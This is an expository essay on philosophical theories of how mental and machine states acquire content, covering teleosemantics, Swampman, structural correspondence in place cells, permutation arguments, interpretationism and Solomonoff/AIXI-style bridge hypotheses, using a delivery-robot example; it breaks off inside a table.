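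Millikan's method assigns the frog's internal state the content "food". The tongue mechanism's function is to feed the frog, and in the past it did so when the state coincided with food, whether or not that food was a fly. The food's small, dark appearance helped the eye find it but did not nourish the frog.

Neander preferred to say that the frog's visual state is about a small, dark, moving thing. On her account, the content of a sensory state depends on what the system that produces it was selected to respond to. A visual system cannot have evolved to respond to something that has no effect on it, and an insect's nutritional value has no effect on a frog's eyes. She added a second condition to avoid concluding that the state is about light or the retina. Evolution favoured frogs that responded to certain patterns of light because this was a means of responding to certain objects, not the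 other way round, so the state is about the objects. Critics have questioned whether this condition fits with the rest of her theory.

On Neander's view, fewer states count as false, since a frog that snaps at a pellet is not wrong. But a frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will snap at an experimenter's hand or its own limbs, and its state is then false.

Neander's and Millikan's accounts disagree about the frog because what feeds the frog differs from what affects its eyes. For the robot, an open door both makes the doorway look dark and lets the robot through, so the two accounts can agree that D is about the door and that D is wrong when a shadow sets it off.

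Paul Pietroski invented a story in 1992 to show what is odd about Millikan's answer. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's account, B means that no snorf are around, even though a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to see a red flag. Pietroski thought that B obviously meant red, which is also what it means on Neander's account.

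Millikan accepted the conclusion. She replied that what a state represents does not have to be its cause, or else no tortoise could think about food, since nutritional value is not visible. Carolyn Price added that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. Neander and Peter Schulte argued that Millikan's contents do not suit the science of vision, which usually holds that a brain represents the visible surfaces of things before it represents what matters about them for survival. These arguments may not conflict, because explaining how a frog's eye works requires knowing what the eye responds to, while explaining why frogs with such eyes survive requires knowing that what they catch is food.

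Millikan's account may also make contents too specific. An infected fly would not have helped the frog, nor would a healthy one with a crow beside it, so perhaps the state means "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replied that the state could have this content only if the frog's visual system had the function of producing states that matched it, which would require the light reaching the eye to carry information about infections and crows. This seems reasonable, but it means that the producer helps to fix the content, whereas many readers had taken her to say that only the consumer did. The frog also needed oxygen and gravity to benefit from its catch, which raises a similar worry. A defender can reply that the content includes only conditions specific to the state, and there is just as much oxygen when the state is absent.

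Other philosophers have proposed that the state means "small, dark, moving food". Still others have defended "fly", because belonging to one natural kind explains why the insects are both visible and edible. Daniel Dennett and, in 2021, Karl Bergman held that nothing settles which of these contents the state has, and that for a frog this does not matter. Bergman compared the indeterminacy to vagueness and argued that human thoughts need not share it. But the indeterminacy matters more than the choice between "the door is open" and "the door is not shut", because it leaves open whether the frog makes a mistake when it swallows a pellet.

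### Starting from desires

David Papineau, who developed his theory at about the same time as Millikan, began with desires. A desire is for whatever effect led selection to favour it. A belief is true in the conditions that guarantee that actions based on it will satisfy the desires behind them. Suppose someone wants food and walks to the fridge because of a certain belief. If there is food in the fridge, the walk will satisfy the desire, so the belief is that there is food in the fridge.

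In practice no action depends on just one belief. The person also needs to believe that the fridge is in the kitchen and that they can open it. Papineau therefore applied the rule to sets of beliefs, and worked out the content of each belief by comparing the different sets that contain it. Even someone whose beliefs are all true may fail, because their success can depend on things they have no beliefs about, such as gravity.

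Desires cause difficulties too. Someone may want to bury a broken phone under a magnolia, which nobody has wanted before, or want the weather to be sunny, which no desire can bring about. Papineau could reply that concepts get their content from simpler beliefs and desires and can then be combined in new ways, but this reply needs working out in detail. In 2016 he proposed a more general theory in terms of producers and consumers, with beliefs and desires as a special case.

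### How a signal acquires a meaning

Selection can also give meaning to signals that start out with none. David Lewis described games with such signals in 1969, and Brian Skyrms later studied how players who don't understand the game could learn to play it.

In the simplest version, a fair coin puts the world in state 1 or state 2. A sender sees the state and sends signal A or signal B. A receiver sees only the signal and does act 1 or act 2. Both win if the act's number matches the state's, and otherwise both lose. There are two perfect codes. One uses A for state 1 and B for state 2, and the other reverses them.

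The players choose by drawing balls from urns. The sender has an urn for each state, which starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, which starts with one ball marked 1 and one marked 2. Both players put back the ball they draw. After a win, each also adds another ball of the same kind to the urn it came from, but after a loss they add nothing.

The players win half the time at first. A game might begin as follows.

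| Round | State | Signal | Act | Result | Chance of winning the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | A | 2 | Win | 51% |
| 2 | 1 | A | 2 | Loss | 51% |
| 3 | 1 | B | 1 | Win | 56% |
| 4 | 2 | A | 2 | Win | 59% |

After round 1, the sender's urn for state 2 has two A balls and one B ball, and the receiver's urn for signal A has two balls marked 2 and one marked 1. So A is now a little more likely in state 2, and act 2 is a little more likely after A. The win in round 3 does the same for B and state 1. By the end of round 4, the sender uses A three times in four when the state is 2, and the receiver responds to A with act 2 three times in four.

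Write *a* and *b* for the numbers of A and B balls in the sender's urn for state 1, and *c* and *d* for the numbers in the urn for state 2. The chance of winning the next round is

1/2 + (*ad* − *bc*)² / [2(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*d* + *c*)(*d* + *b*)].

After round 4 the counts are 1, 2, 3 and 1, which gives a chance of winning of 1/2 + 25/288, or about 59%. The chance is never below a half, and it equals a half when *ad* = *bc*, because the sender is then as likely to send A in one state as in the other and the signals carry no information. A is becoming a sign of state 1 if *ad* is larger than *bc*, and of state 2 if *bc* is larger. On average, each round widens the existing gap between *ad* and *bc*.

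*Learning to signal*, by Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, proved that the proportion of wins tends to 1 with probability 1, and that the players are equally likely to settle on either of the two codes. The game also has "babbling" equilibria, in which the sender ignores the state and the receiver ignores the signal, so neither can do better by changing strategy alone. But the players do not get stuck there, because chance wins disturb the balance and learning magnifies the disturbance.

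This result requires exactly two equally likely states. When one state is more likely, simulations by Argiento and colleagues suggest that the receiver can learn to ignore the signal and always do the act that suits that state. If the robot's camera and motors had to learn together in this way, with the door closed 80% of the time, the motors might learn to stay still. Staying still would be right on 80% of trips, and D would have no meaning for the motors.

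With three states, three signals and three acts, the players can also settle on a partly informative code. The sender sends the first signal in both state 1 and state 2, and uses the other two signals interchangeably for state 3. The receiver always gets state 3 right but has to guess between the other two, so if the states are equally likely, the players win two thirds of the time. Some simulations appeared to end this way, but learning was so slow that the paper left open whether the players would stay there forever.

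Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, settled the question for any number of states and signals. They proved that the average payoff rises towards a limit, and they identified the codes that players can end up with. A code is possible as long as any state with more than one signal shares none of them with another state. The partly informative code meets this condition, because states 1 and 2 share their only signal and no other state uses either of state 3's two signals.

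In that code the first signal means "state 1 or state 2". The disjunction reflects how the players use the signal, and the signal would be wrong if the sender sent it in state 3, so this is not a case of the disjunction problem.

### Optimising for accuracy

In *Teleosemantics!* (2023), Abram Demski proposed a version of teleosemantics that defines meaning without mentioning biology. On his account, a symbol means whatever it has been optimised to reflect accurately. The optimiser might be evolution, a brain correcting its own beliefs, or a person drawing a map.

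This explains why a map is about its territory and not the other way round, even though the mutual information between them is the same in both directions. Changing either one could make them match, but the map is about the territory because the mapmaker changes the map. In the signalling game, a perfect code also lets one infer the signal from the state as easily as the state from the signal. But the coin picks the states regardless of the signals, while reinforcement changes how the sender uses the signals until they match the states. If the robot instead used D as an order and pushed the door until it matched D, the relation would be reversed, and D would be like the shopping list.

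Demski also thinks his account makes meaning more local than an account based on how well the whole map fits the land. Someone short of paper might write a love letter on a map. The letter would spoil the map's fit, but it would have its own meaning because the writer chose its words for a different purpose from the mapmaker's.

However, optimising for accuracy is not quite the same as optimising for success. If missed deliveries are far worse for the robot than collisions, a routine that rewards deliveries may select a detector that fires too readily and is wrong more often. Millikan's account still applies, because it depends only on what explains the successes. On Demski's wording, the routine has to be described as optimising for accuracy among other things, and as giving up some accuracy for something else.

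Lies are a harder problem, because someone who says "the sun is green today" to deceive has not chosen the sentence for its accuracy, but it still means that the sun is green. In *Meaning and Agency*, Demski (2023) sought an alternative to theories that equate a signal's meaning with the information it carries, partly because they cannot define lying. If a known liar says that the ice is safe, a listener may reasonably conclude that it is dangerous, but the words do not mean that. Demski acknowledged that lies are a problem for his own theory too.

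Demski (2025), in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, prefers to say that a liar's words get their meaning from the whole community, which maintains it by discouraging lies and correcting misuse. If a speaker says "wire" when he means a hose, he is optimising the word to match hoses, but the word does not come to mean "hose" because other speakers are working against him and are more powerful. An alternative is that a sentence means whatever the speaker is trying to make the listener believe. But the listener's belief also needs a meaning, and if that depended on what the belief was meant to communicate to someone else, or to the listener's later self, the explanation would never end.

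This works for public words, but a belief held because it is comforting raises the same difficulty, and no community regulates a person's private states. Perhaps the parts of the belief got their meanings from other beliefs that the brain optimised for accuracy, much as Papineau's reply about new desires suggests.

### Swampman

In 1987 Davidson imagined a chance collision of particles in a swamp that produces an exact physical copy of him, called Swampman. Swampman would talk just as Davidson did, and Davidson's friends would notice no difference. But Swampman has no ancestors, has never learned anything and was not designed. If content depends on a history of selection, then he has no beliefs or desires when he appears, and the sounds he makes are not about anything.

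Many people find it hard to believe that Swampman has no beliefs. Millikan and Neander replied that their intuition is mistaken. Before anyone knew chemistry, it was natural to think there could be water without H₂O, but on Putnam's account of the word "water" that was wrong. In the same way, it may be natural but wrong to think that Swampman has beliefs.

In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman* (2001), Papineau gave up this reply after a student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to eat Swamppeople. Papineau first thought of answering that they might still be conscious. But Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that most people will eat cows, which are presumably conscious too, and that killing people is worse because they have plans and relationships. Without beliefs and desires, Swamppeople would have neither, yet it would clearly be wrong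 to eat them.

In his new reply, Papineau distinguished the role that beliefs play in someone's behaviour from whatever fills that role. He argued that states with a history of selection fill it in the actual world, but something else might fill it in an imaginary world, and we would care about the creatures there because of the role. Similarly, someone dying of thirst in an alien desert would drink from a pool of XYZ, but that is no evidence against the theory that water is H₂O. Papineau accepted that his theory of belief would be false if plenty of Swamppeople actually existed.

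So his reply works only if no such creatures exist. *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* (Peters 2014) offers a similar objection that uses only real organisms. Schulte objects that if a Swampman with beliefs is even possible, then having beliefs cannot consist in having a history of selection. Papineau's reply also makes it less clear why the history matters, since that history is not a fact about what a state can do now. He gives the analogy of a bicycle that someone now uses as a spinning wheel. Anyone who knew everything about how it worked would learn nothing more from its origin, but for everyone else, knowing that it was designed as a bicycle helps explain why it spins cotton badly.

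Demski thinks one can choose between two senses of "optimised". In the historical sense, a thing is optimised if some process in its past actually optimised it. In the structural sense, a thing is optimised if it is as one would predict if something had optimised it, whether or not anything did. Swampman's thoughts are optimised only in the structural sense.

Choosing the historical sense means accepting that Swampman's thoughts are about nothing when he appears. Demski suggests that this might not last long, because Swampman's brain would start correcting his thoughts as soon as he looked around. Someone who thinks that only evolution can do the optimising can't give that answer. The historical sense also creates a problem for any reasoner that wants to know what its own states are about. If an exact copy of the robot came together by chance, neither machine could tell from its circuits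 whether it was the one whose D meant anything.

In the structural sense, Swampman has thoughts straight away, but this sense has a different problem. The universe contains so much randomly moving gas that somewhere, for an instant, some of it may spell out "1+1=2". Considered by itself, that patch of gas looks as we would expect if someone had arranged it to state a truth. Demski accepts that it would mean something on the structural view. He doubts that it helps to reply that chance better explains gas in general, because we need to be able to ask what an individual thing means.

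In the discussion of Demski's posts, James Diacoumis suggested a way to attribute content to Swampman's states but not to the gas's. He argued that content needs a producer and a consumer in the right causal arrangement, but that neither needs a history. Swampman has eyes that produce states and muscles that respond to them, while the gas has neither. Diacoumis admitted that this brings back an old difficulty. In the historical theory, past selection determines which consumer counts and what counts as success for it. Without that history, several consumers may fit the same state equally well, and the present structure has to determine which one gives the state its content.

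## Structural resemblance and the many interpretations that fit

A map can guide a stranger through a town even if nobody remembers who drew it, because distances on the paper match distances on the ground whatever the map's history. If states inside a head or a machine matched the world in this way, their present structure might be enough to make them about it.

Suppose the delivery robot has one memory cell for each door in the building, and a link between two cells whenever there is a direct route between their doors. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, calls this kind of match a structural correspondence. Let V be a relation among internal states and H a relation among things in the world. They correspond if some function *f* assigns a thing to each state in such a way that, for any states *i* and *j*,

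V(*i*, *j*) if and only if H(*f*(*i*), *f*(*j*)).

In the robot, V is the relation between linked cells, H is the relation between doors joined by a direct route, and *f* assigns each cell its door. A structural representation is a set of states that represent things, where a relation among the states also represents a relation among those things. A correspondence alone does not make this so. If the robot plans a delivery by finding the path with the fewest links, it relies on the match between links and routes. But the match has no effect on what the robot does if nothing in its program reads the links.

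### Place cells

The standard example in an animal is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory and navigation. It contains place cells, neurons that each fire when the rat is in a particular place. Shea points out that these responses alone don't make the cells a map, because each cell could respond to its own place without any connection to the others. The cells' positions in the brain don't match the layout of the places, but cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, so when the rat is resting, they can fire in a sequence that corresponds to a route.

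In *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) recorded these sequences in four rats searching for liquid chocolate in a two-metre-square arena with 36 wells. In each trial, the chocolate was first in an unpredictable well and then in a "home" well, which stayed the same all day and changed on the second day. The researchers never repeated an unpredictable well in the first 19 trials of each day, so each of those trips home started from a different place. The rats took shorter paths to the home well than to the others, which suggests that they remembered where it was.

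Pfeiffer and Foster recorded up to 250 cells at once and used a statistical model to estimate which place the firing corresponded to at each moment. While a rat stood still, the estimated place often swept across the arena. They found 2,028 of these sequences, which lasted about a tenth of a second on average and covered between 40 cm and 2 m. When the rat was away from the home well, the sequences ended there more often than anywhere else. They also matched the path the rat took next better than the path it had just taken, even in the first 19 trials. The rats did not tend to face the way they were about to go, so the sequences were not just running through whatever lay in front of them.

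This is good evidence that the activity anticipates the rat's path, but weaker evidence that the rat uses it to choose one. Pfeiffer and Foster only speculate about how the sequences might guide behaviour, and *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples* (2022) still describes that role as postulated. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) reports that animals can take new routes to a fixed goal even when the hippocampus is not working. Finding a goal that moves every day may depend more on the hippocampus. Pfeiffer and Foster also cite experiments that used electrical stimulation to interrupt the bursts of activity that accompany such sequences. The results pointed to a role for the bursts in working memory, so the bursts do seem to affect what the animal can do.

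### Newman's objection

Even if the rat plans with this structure, something must still make the structure about the arena, because the same structure fits many other things.

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised this problem for Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Newman replied that knowing only that some relation with a certain structure holds among the things in that world tells us almost nothing except how many things there are, because given enough things, there is always a relation among them with that structure.

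For example, suppose the robot's map has three cells, with cell 1 linked to cell 2 and cell 2 linked to cell 3. We can define a relation among three mugs that holds only from the red mug to the blue one and from the blue mug to the green one. The map then corresponds perfectly to the mugs. Three mugs form nine ordered pairs, and a relation can include or leave out each pair, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible relations among them. Whatever links the map had, one of these relations would match them.

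In a larger example from Shea, the Survey of India took decades in the nineteenth century, although the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded to India's settlements, mountains and rivers under some mapping. The pebbles were useless as a map because nobody could have identified the relevant relation among them without already knowing India's geography.

One might hope that knowing which sentences are true would narrow things down. Putnam argued that it does not.

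### Permuting the doors

The later model of the robot keeps a table of doors. Suppose there are three doors, and 1 refers to the kitchen door, 2 to the storeroom door and 3 to the door at the end of the corridor. Only the end door is open, so the entry (3, open) is true, and (1, open) and (2, open) would be false.

Now shift every referent along by one. Let π be the permutation that takes the kitchen door to the storeroom door, the storeroom door to the end door, and the end door to the kitchen door. Apply it to what the numbers refer to and also to what the label "open" applies to:

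ref′(*n*) = π(ref(*n*)), and ext′(open) = π(ext(open)).

On this new scheme, "open" picks out a different property, which we can call "quopen". The storeroom door is quopen when the kitchen door is open, the end door is quopen when the storeroom door is open, and the kitchen door is quopen when the end door is open.

| Entry | Intended reading | Permuted reading | Truth value on both readings |
|---|---|---|---|
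| (1, open) | The kitchen door is open | The storeroom door is quopen | False |
| (2, open) | The storeroom door is open | The end door is quopen | False |
| (3, open) | The end door is open | The kitchen door is quopen | True |

No entry changes its truth value. This works for any set of things and any permutation, because π never sends two things to the same place, and so

π(ref(*n*)) ∈ π(ext(*F*)) if and only if ref(*n*) ∈ ext(*F*).

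Sentences built with "not" and "or" keep their truth values because their parts do. "Some door is open" keeps its truth value too, since there are as many quopen doors as open ones. If the table also records which doors are next to each other, one can permute both doors in every pair. If somebody opens the kitchen door tomorrow, the readings will still agree, because the storeroom door will then be quopen. Three doors allow five permuted schemes besides the intended one, and twenty doors allow more than two billion billion.

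So even a complete list of which sentences would be true in which circumstances does not determine what the parts of the sentences refer to. Mentioning open doors in the definition of "quopen" does not disqualify it, because someone who started with "quopen" could define "open" in the same roundabout way, by saying that the end door is open when the kitchen door is quopen, and so on. Something other than the order of definition has to make "open" the better candidate.

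### Lewis and natural properties

David Lewis replied that some properties are better candidates for reference because they are more natural than others. According to Chalmers's *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, Lewis counted the fundamental properties of physics as perfectly natural, and other properties as more or less natural depending roughly on how easily they can be defined from the fundamental ones. On this view, the correct assignment of referents is the one that best combines naturalness with fit to what people accept. "Gold" refers to the element, and not to everything that is either the element or fool's gold, partly because the element is more natural.

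This helps with the doors, because being open is simpler than being quopen, which depends on the state of a different door in each case. But even if "open" keeps its ordinary meaning, we can still swap which doors the kitchen and storeroom entries refer to. Both doors are shut at the moment, so every entry keeps its truth value, and neither door is more natural than the other. The swap fails only if we also require the entries to be correct when someone opens one of the doors.

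Even that requirement doesn't help with the twin robot in the other building. If people always open and shut the matching doors at the same times, each robot's table is as accurate about the other building as about its own. The dark patch is also a problem, because a pattern of light is probably easier to define in physical terms than an open door.

Chalmers raises a different objection, asking whether naturalness can ever override the considered judgments of speakers who know all the relevant facts except those about reference. If it can, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle, which is more natural than Europe's actual outline, and nearly everyone would be wrong about where Europe ends (he credits this example to John Hawthorne). If it can't, speakers seem to already mean something like "the natural kind that fits this description", and naturalness would matter because it is part of what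 they have in mind.

Lewis could say that naturalness only decides between interpretations that fit speakers' judgments equally well. Chalmers replies that naturalness would then need to settle the reference of just one word, "natural", and descriptions containing that word could settle the reference of the others. He finds this odd. He also points out that something has to connect a word with a description, and suggests that the word's role in people's inferences might do this. The robot has no considered judgments about its table, so Chalmers's dilemma does not apply to it directly. But it can't get the benefit of naturalness from a description containing the word "natural".

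### Adding a causal constraint

The permuted scheme seems wrong because the kitchen door has no effect on entry 3. If we require each number to refer to the door that regularly causes changes in its entry, then 3 refers to the end door, and the twin robot's entries are about the doors in its own building.

Putnam answered that this requirement is "just more theory". The theorist has added a sentence, "3 refers to the door that causes changes in entry 3", and we can reinterpret "causes" just as we reinterpreted "open". We can say that a door "quauses" changes in an entry if it is the door to which π maps the real cause of those changes. The kitchen door quauses the changes in entry 3, so the new sentence is also true on the permuted reading.

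Chalmers explains why this answer fails. The constraint is that a certain causal relation must hold, and it can hold whether or not anyone states a theory about it. Light from the end door changes entry 3, and reinterpreting the word "causes" will not make light from the kitchen door change it.

Lewis accepted that a constraint could work in this way, but he didn't think causation was the right one. People agree that "Gödel" refers to the man their use of the name comes from. Lewis took this to show that the causal link is part of the description they associate with the name. Chalmers notes that the same reasoning would apply to naturalness. This reasoning has less force for the robot, which associates no description with entry 3. So a causal constraint eliminates the permuted schemes for the doors, but it doesn't solve the distance problem.

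### Correspondences that a system exploits

Shea's own solution is to limit which relations can take part in a correspondence. He calls a structural correspondence exploitable if it meets two conditions:

1. The relation among the internal states is one that the system's later processing is systematically sensitive to.
2. The things in the world and the relation among them matter to the system, given what it has the function of achieving.

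For Shea, a correspondence contributes to content when it directly explains how the system achieves certain outcomes. The system must reach these outcomes reliably from different starting points, and selection, learning, survival or deliberate design must have stabilised them.

The pebbles fail as a representation because no one's behaviour depends on the contrived relation among them. The alarm calls of vervet monkeys are a less obvious case. The monkeys have different calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, which are usually found at different heights, so a relation among the calls corresponds to "higher than". But a monkey that hears the eagle call responds without comparing that call with the others, so this relation represents nothing.

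Shea says the same about the honey bee's dance, although different dances correspond neatly to different directions. A bee follows one dance and flies off, without comparing that dance with another to work out the direction. A rat planning a route, by contrast, uses the connections among many place cells on a single occasion. On his account, each dance is about a place because it correlates with that place, whereas the connections among place cells represent which places are near one another.

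A toy car designed by the philosopher Robert Cummins shows how fine the distinction can be. As the car moves, its wheels pull a slotted card past a pin, which follows the slot and steers the car. The bends in the slot match the bends in a track. If the pin and the car start in matching positions, the car gets round the track because distances on the card match distances on the ground. If the car instead detected its position at every moment and adjusted the pin accordingly, its success would no longer depend on that match.

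Shea's account also deals with permutations. Suppose we permute the places in Pfeiffer and Foster's arena and replace "near" with a relation that fits the new assignment. The sequences of cells still correspond to something, but a rat that follows a short sequence reaches the chocolate quickly because the places along it are near one another in the ordinary sense. The permuted relation doesn't explain why the trip was short. Similarly, the robot delivers its parcel because the end door is open, and the fact that the kitchen door is quopen explains the delivery only by way of the end door.

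Correlation still matters, since Shea thinks most place cells stand for particular places because they fire there. Structure can then extend representation to a new cell that responds to no location. If the cell had the right connections to other place cells, it would represent a location too, just as an unlabelled dot on a map does. Shea also requires the relation among the states to exist independently of how later processing reacts to them. Otherwise a list of arbitrary reactions could define any relation, and Newman's problem would return.

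This is the most successful reply for simple systems, but much of its success comes from the second condition. What matters to a system depends on its functions, which usually depend on its history, so an appeal to structure still depends on history. The account also assumes there is a fact about which relation explains a success. Shea accepts that explanation leaves some contents unsettled, such as whether a place cell's content is more like "here" or more like a name.

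### The best overall interpretation

Interpretationists accept that many schemes fit and say that a state's content is whatever the best overall interpretation assigns to it. Davidson starts with which sentences a speaker accepts in which circumstances and looks for meanings that make most of the speaker's beliefs true. Lewis starts with all the physical facts about a person and looks for beliefs and desires that make sense of what the person does. Dennett proposes taking what he calls the intentional stance, which means treating a system as a rational agent, working out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that if this works reliably, the system really has those beliefs.

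None of these views requires an actual interpreter. A set of states could have a best interpretation that nobody has worked out, just as a chess position can have a best move that nobody has found. But what the states are about then depends on what makes an interpretation best.

Prediction alone doesn't seem to be enough. Suppose D is high. If we interpret the robot as wanting to go through the door and believing it is open, we correctly predict that it will drive forward. We predict the same thing if we interpret it as wanting to approach dark patches and believing there is one ahead. On the second interpretation it has no false beliefs, even on shadowy afternoons, so a rule that favours true beliefs would favour that interpretation. An interpretationist can reply that delivering parcels is a more sensible thing to want than approaching dark patches. That seems right, but it is hard to say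 what a robot has reason to want without mentioning what somebody built or trained it to do.

Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, holds that the correct interpretation is the one on which the agent responds best to reasons. He uses this to rule out permuted, or "twisted", interpretations of thoughts. Suppose Sally sees several red balls turn upwards and concludes that all red balls do. A twisted interpretation assigns some bizarre property to her concept of red and makes other misassignments that cancel out the error. But that property wouldn't help explain what she has seen, so she would be reasoning badly. The ordinary interpretation is correct because it makes her more reasonable. On this view, naturalness matters because of its role in good reasoning.

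Imogen Dickie objects that this works only if the balls' colour really explains something. Suppose a demon is hitting the balls around on a whim. Being red then explains no more than the twisted property does, yet Sally can still think about the ball she is watching. Williams replies that an explanation can be good without being true. Sally's evidence is misleading, but she reasons well from it, and her way of reasoning is reliable in normal worlds, which do not include the demon's. This reply depends on his disputable view of what justifies a belief.

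Williams also thinks that what an agent believes depends on what goes on inside it. A creature could behave just like Sally by looking up every response in an enormous table. Even for a robot with a one-bit camera, a table covering 100 successive readings would need more than 10³⁰ entries. We could use the intentional stance to predict the creature's behaviour as well as we predict Sally's, but Williams thinks the creature would be "as dumb as a toaster" and would not share her beliefs.

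Demski's example of a blindfolded traveller who mistakes Paris for London is a problem for any view that equates the best interpretation with the best fit. In *Teleosemantics!*, Demski compares finding the best fit to sliding a semi-transparent map over the land until it lines up as well as possible. If too many beliefs are false, the map may line up better with somewhere else, or may not line up anywhere.

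Suppose the traveller's guide describes the streets of Paris accurately but places them in London. Over the following months, the traveller forms thousands of beliefs about "London" that fit Paris. If we assign meanings by counting true beliefs, the traveller's "London" may eventually come to mean Paris, making "I am in London" true. That seems wrong, because the traveller is still making the original mistake.

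An interpretationist who follows Williams can reply that we should judge an interpretation by how reasonable it makes the traveller's beliefs, not by how many it makes true. The traveller had plenty of evidence about London before the trip and has since heard from a trusted guide that this is London, so their false belief that they are in London is reasonable. If "London" now meant Paris, the traveller would have come to believe that they were in Paris, with no evidence for it. So the belief is still about London, and false, however many details the guide supplies.

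This answers the objection about error, but it assumes that the traveller's experiences already count as evidence about particular things. Williams explains what experiences are about by their function of being produced by those things, which relies again on the theories of selection. Demski's complaint that each part's meaning would depend on all the others still applies when the standard is reasonableness. Whether the traveller's thought is about London depends on memories from long before the trip, so to learn what one of its states is about, a reasoner might have to examine all the others.

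## Linking experience to a world that contains the reasoner

A reasoner has no direct access to whatever determines what its states are about. It has a stream of inputs, from which it must work out what kind of world it is in and which part of that world it is. The best-known formal theories of learning describe how to predict these inputs very well, but they treat the predictor as if it were outside the world.

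### Predicting inputs from outside

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor, now known as Solomonoff induction. In the version that Soares (2015) gives in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, the environment sends the agent one bit per turn and the agent predicts the next one. An environment can be any computer program that writes out bits one after another. A program that is ℓ bits long starts with the weight

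2^(−ℓ),

so each extra bit of length halves the weight. This builds in a preference for simple explanations. After each turn, the predictor discards every program that got the latest bit wrong. The probability it gives to a 1 on the next turn is the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs whose next bit is 1.

Suppose the bits so far are 0101 and only two programs have survived. One is 10 bits long and alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The other is 14 bits long and writes 0101 followed by endless 1s. The shorter program gets 2⁴, or 16, times the weight of the longer one, so the predictor gives a probability of 16/17, or about 94%, that the next bit is 0. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if the bits come from any computable probability distribution, the full method's predictions converge to the true probabilities. No computer could run the full method, because it uses every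 possible program.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, from 2000, adds actions and rewards. Write *a* for an action and *e* for what the agent receives in return, which is an observation together with a reward. If the agent takes the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, the inputs *e*₁ to *e*ₘ have the weight

*W*(*e*₁…*e*ₘ | *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)),

where the sum covers every program *q* that outputs those inputs when it receives those actions. At each turn AIXI looks ahead to a fixed horizon and uses these weights to calculate the expected total reward of each action, on the assumption that it will also choose the best action at every later turn. It then takes the action with the highest expected total.

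Both theories describe Cartesian agents, and each hypothesis is a program at the other end of a channel from the agent. Demski and Garrabrant point out that AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable environments, so none of its hypotheses could contain AIXI.

Suppose a Solomonoff predictor receives the readings of register D. One program that fits them might simulate the whole building, including the light in the corridor. To output D's readings rather than, say, the temperature in the kitchen, the program also needs an instruction that picks out one place in the simulation and turns what is there into bits. This instruction links the simulated world to the predictor's inputs, but Solomonoff's theory does not treat it separately from the physics and counts it only as part of the program's length.

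### Cai's colours and tiles

Rob Bensinger gave the missing link a name in *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013), which he wrote up from ideas that Yudkowsky had posted online. He imagined an agent called Cai whose only experiences are colours: cyan (C), yellow (Y) and magenta (M). So far it has had

CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY

and it has to predict what comes next. Cai starts from the assumption that the world is a grid of nine tiles, three by three, each of which is white, grey or black. The tiles change according to fixed laws, and a tile affects only the tiles directly above, below and beside it. Cai takes itself to be the black tile in the middle. It therefore has four neighbours, and it supposes that each group of four colours shows the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order.

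Cai can explain its experiences in at least two ways.

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| How tiles look to Cai | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta | The same, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan |
| How tiles change | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, but a white tile between a white one and a grey one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it has a third white neighbour | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, and nothing else changes |

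The hypotheses differ on the third group of colours, CYCM, in which the tile to the north looked cyan. Under Hypothesis A that tile was black, while under Hypothesis B it was grey and Cai misperceived it. Both fit everything so far, but they lead to different predictions about what Cai will see later.

Each hypothesis has a physical part, about tiles, and a part that connects tiles with colours. Cai needs the second part because its data and its physics are of different types. The laws of the grid describe only how shades of tile follow one another, so by themselves they imply nothing about which colours Cai will experience. Bensinger calls this mismatch a type error, the programmer's term for an operation on the wrong kind of data. Renaming the tiles "cyan", "yellow" and "magenta" would not help, because Cai would still have to connect the cyan it experiences with the cyan it supposes is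 out there. People have the same problem when they describe the world in terms of atoms and fields and their experience in terms of red and green.

A bridge hypothesis is an uncertain, revisable belief that links a reasoner's experiences to physical states in its world-model. An engineer could instead install the link as a fixed axiom. Bensinger argues against this because no engineer is certain how an AI's perceptual states arise from physics, and an AI that couldn't revise the link would be no better informed about it than its designer. The hardware may also change. And if a better theory replaces the tiles in the world-model with something smaller, the reasoner will need a new bridge, which is one form of the ontology identification problem.

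Bridges can also link experiences to the reasoner's own hardware. An AI that looked at its transistors through a microscope would see that each had a positive or a negative voltage, but it would still have to work out which voltage corresponded to the 1s in its data. Even a reading of its memory use can be evidence about the world, since it shows that the world contains a machine with at least that much memory.

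Hypothesis B shows how a reasoner can represent its own mistakes. The delivery robot could explain its afternoon collisions by assuming a strange physics in which open doors become solid after noon. Or it could keep its physics simple and change the bridge, so that a high D in the afternoon sometimes comes from a shadow. Only the second explanation includes the belief that D is sometimes wrong.

### The price of a bridge

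Bensinger argues that a reasoner has to trade off the complexity of its physics against that of its bridge, but he does not say how to weigh the two. One natural choice is to follow Solomonoff and add their description lengths. The figures in this table are invented, and all four hypotheses fit the data equally well.

| Hypothesis | Physics | Bridge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated laws with a simple bridge | 120 bits | 15 bits | 135 bits |
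| Simple laws with a complicated bridge | 90 bits | 40 bits | 130 bits |
| The universe is a single apricot | 20 bits | 900 bits | 920 bits |
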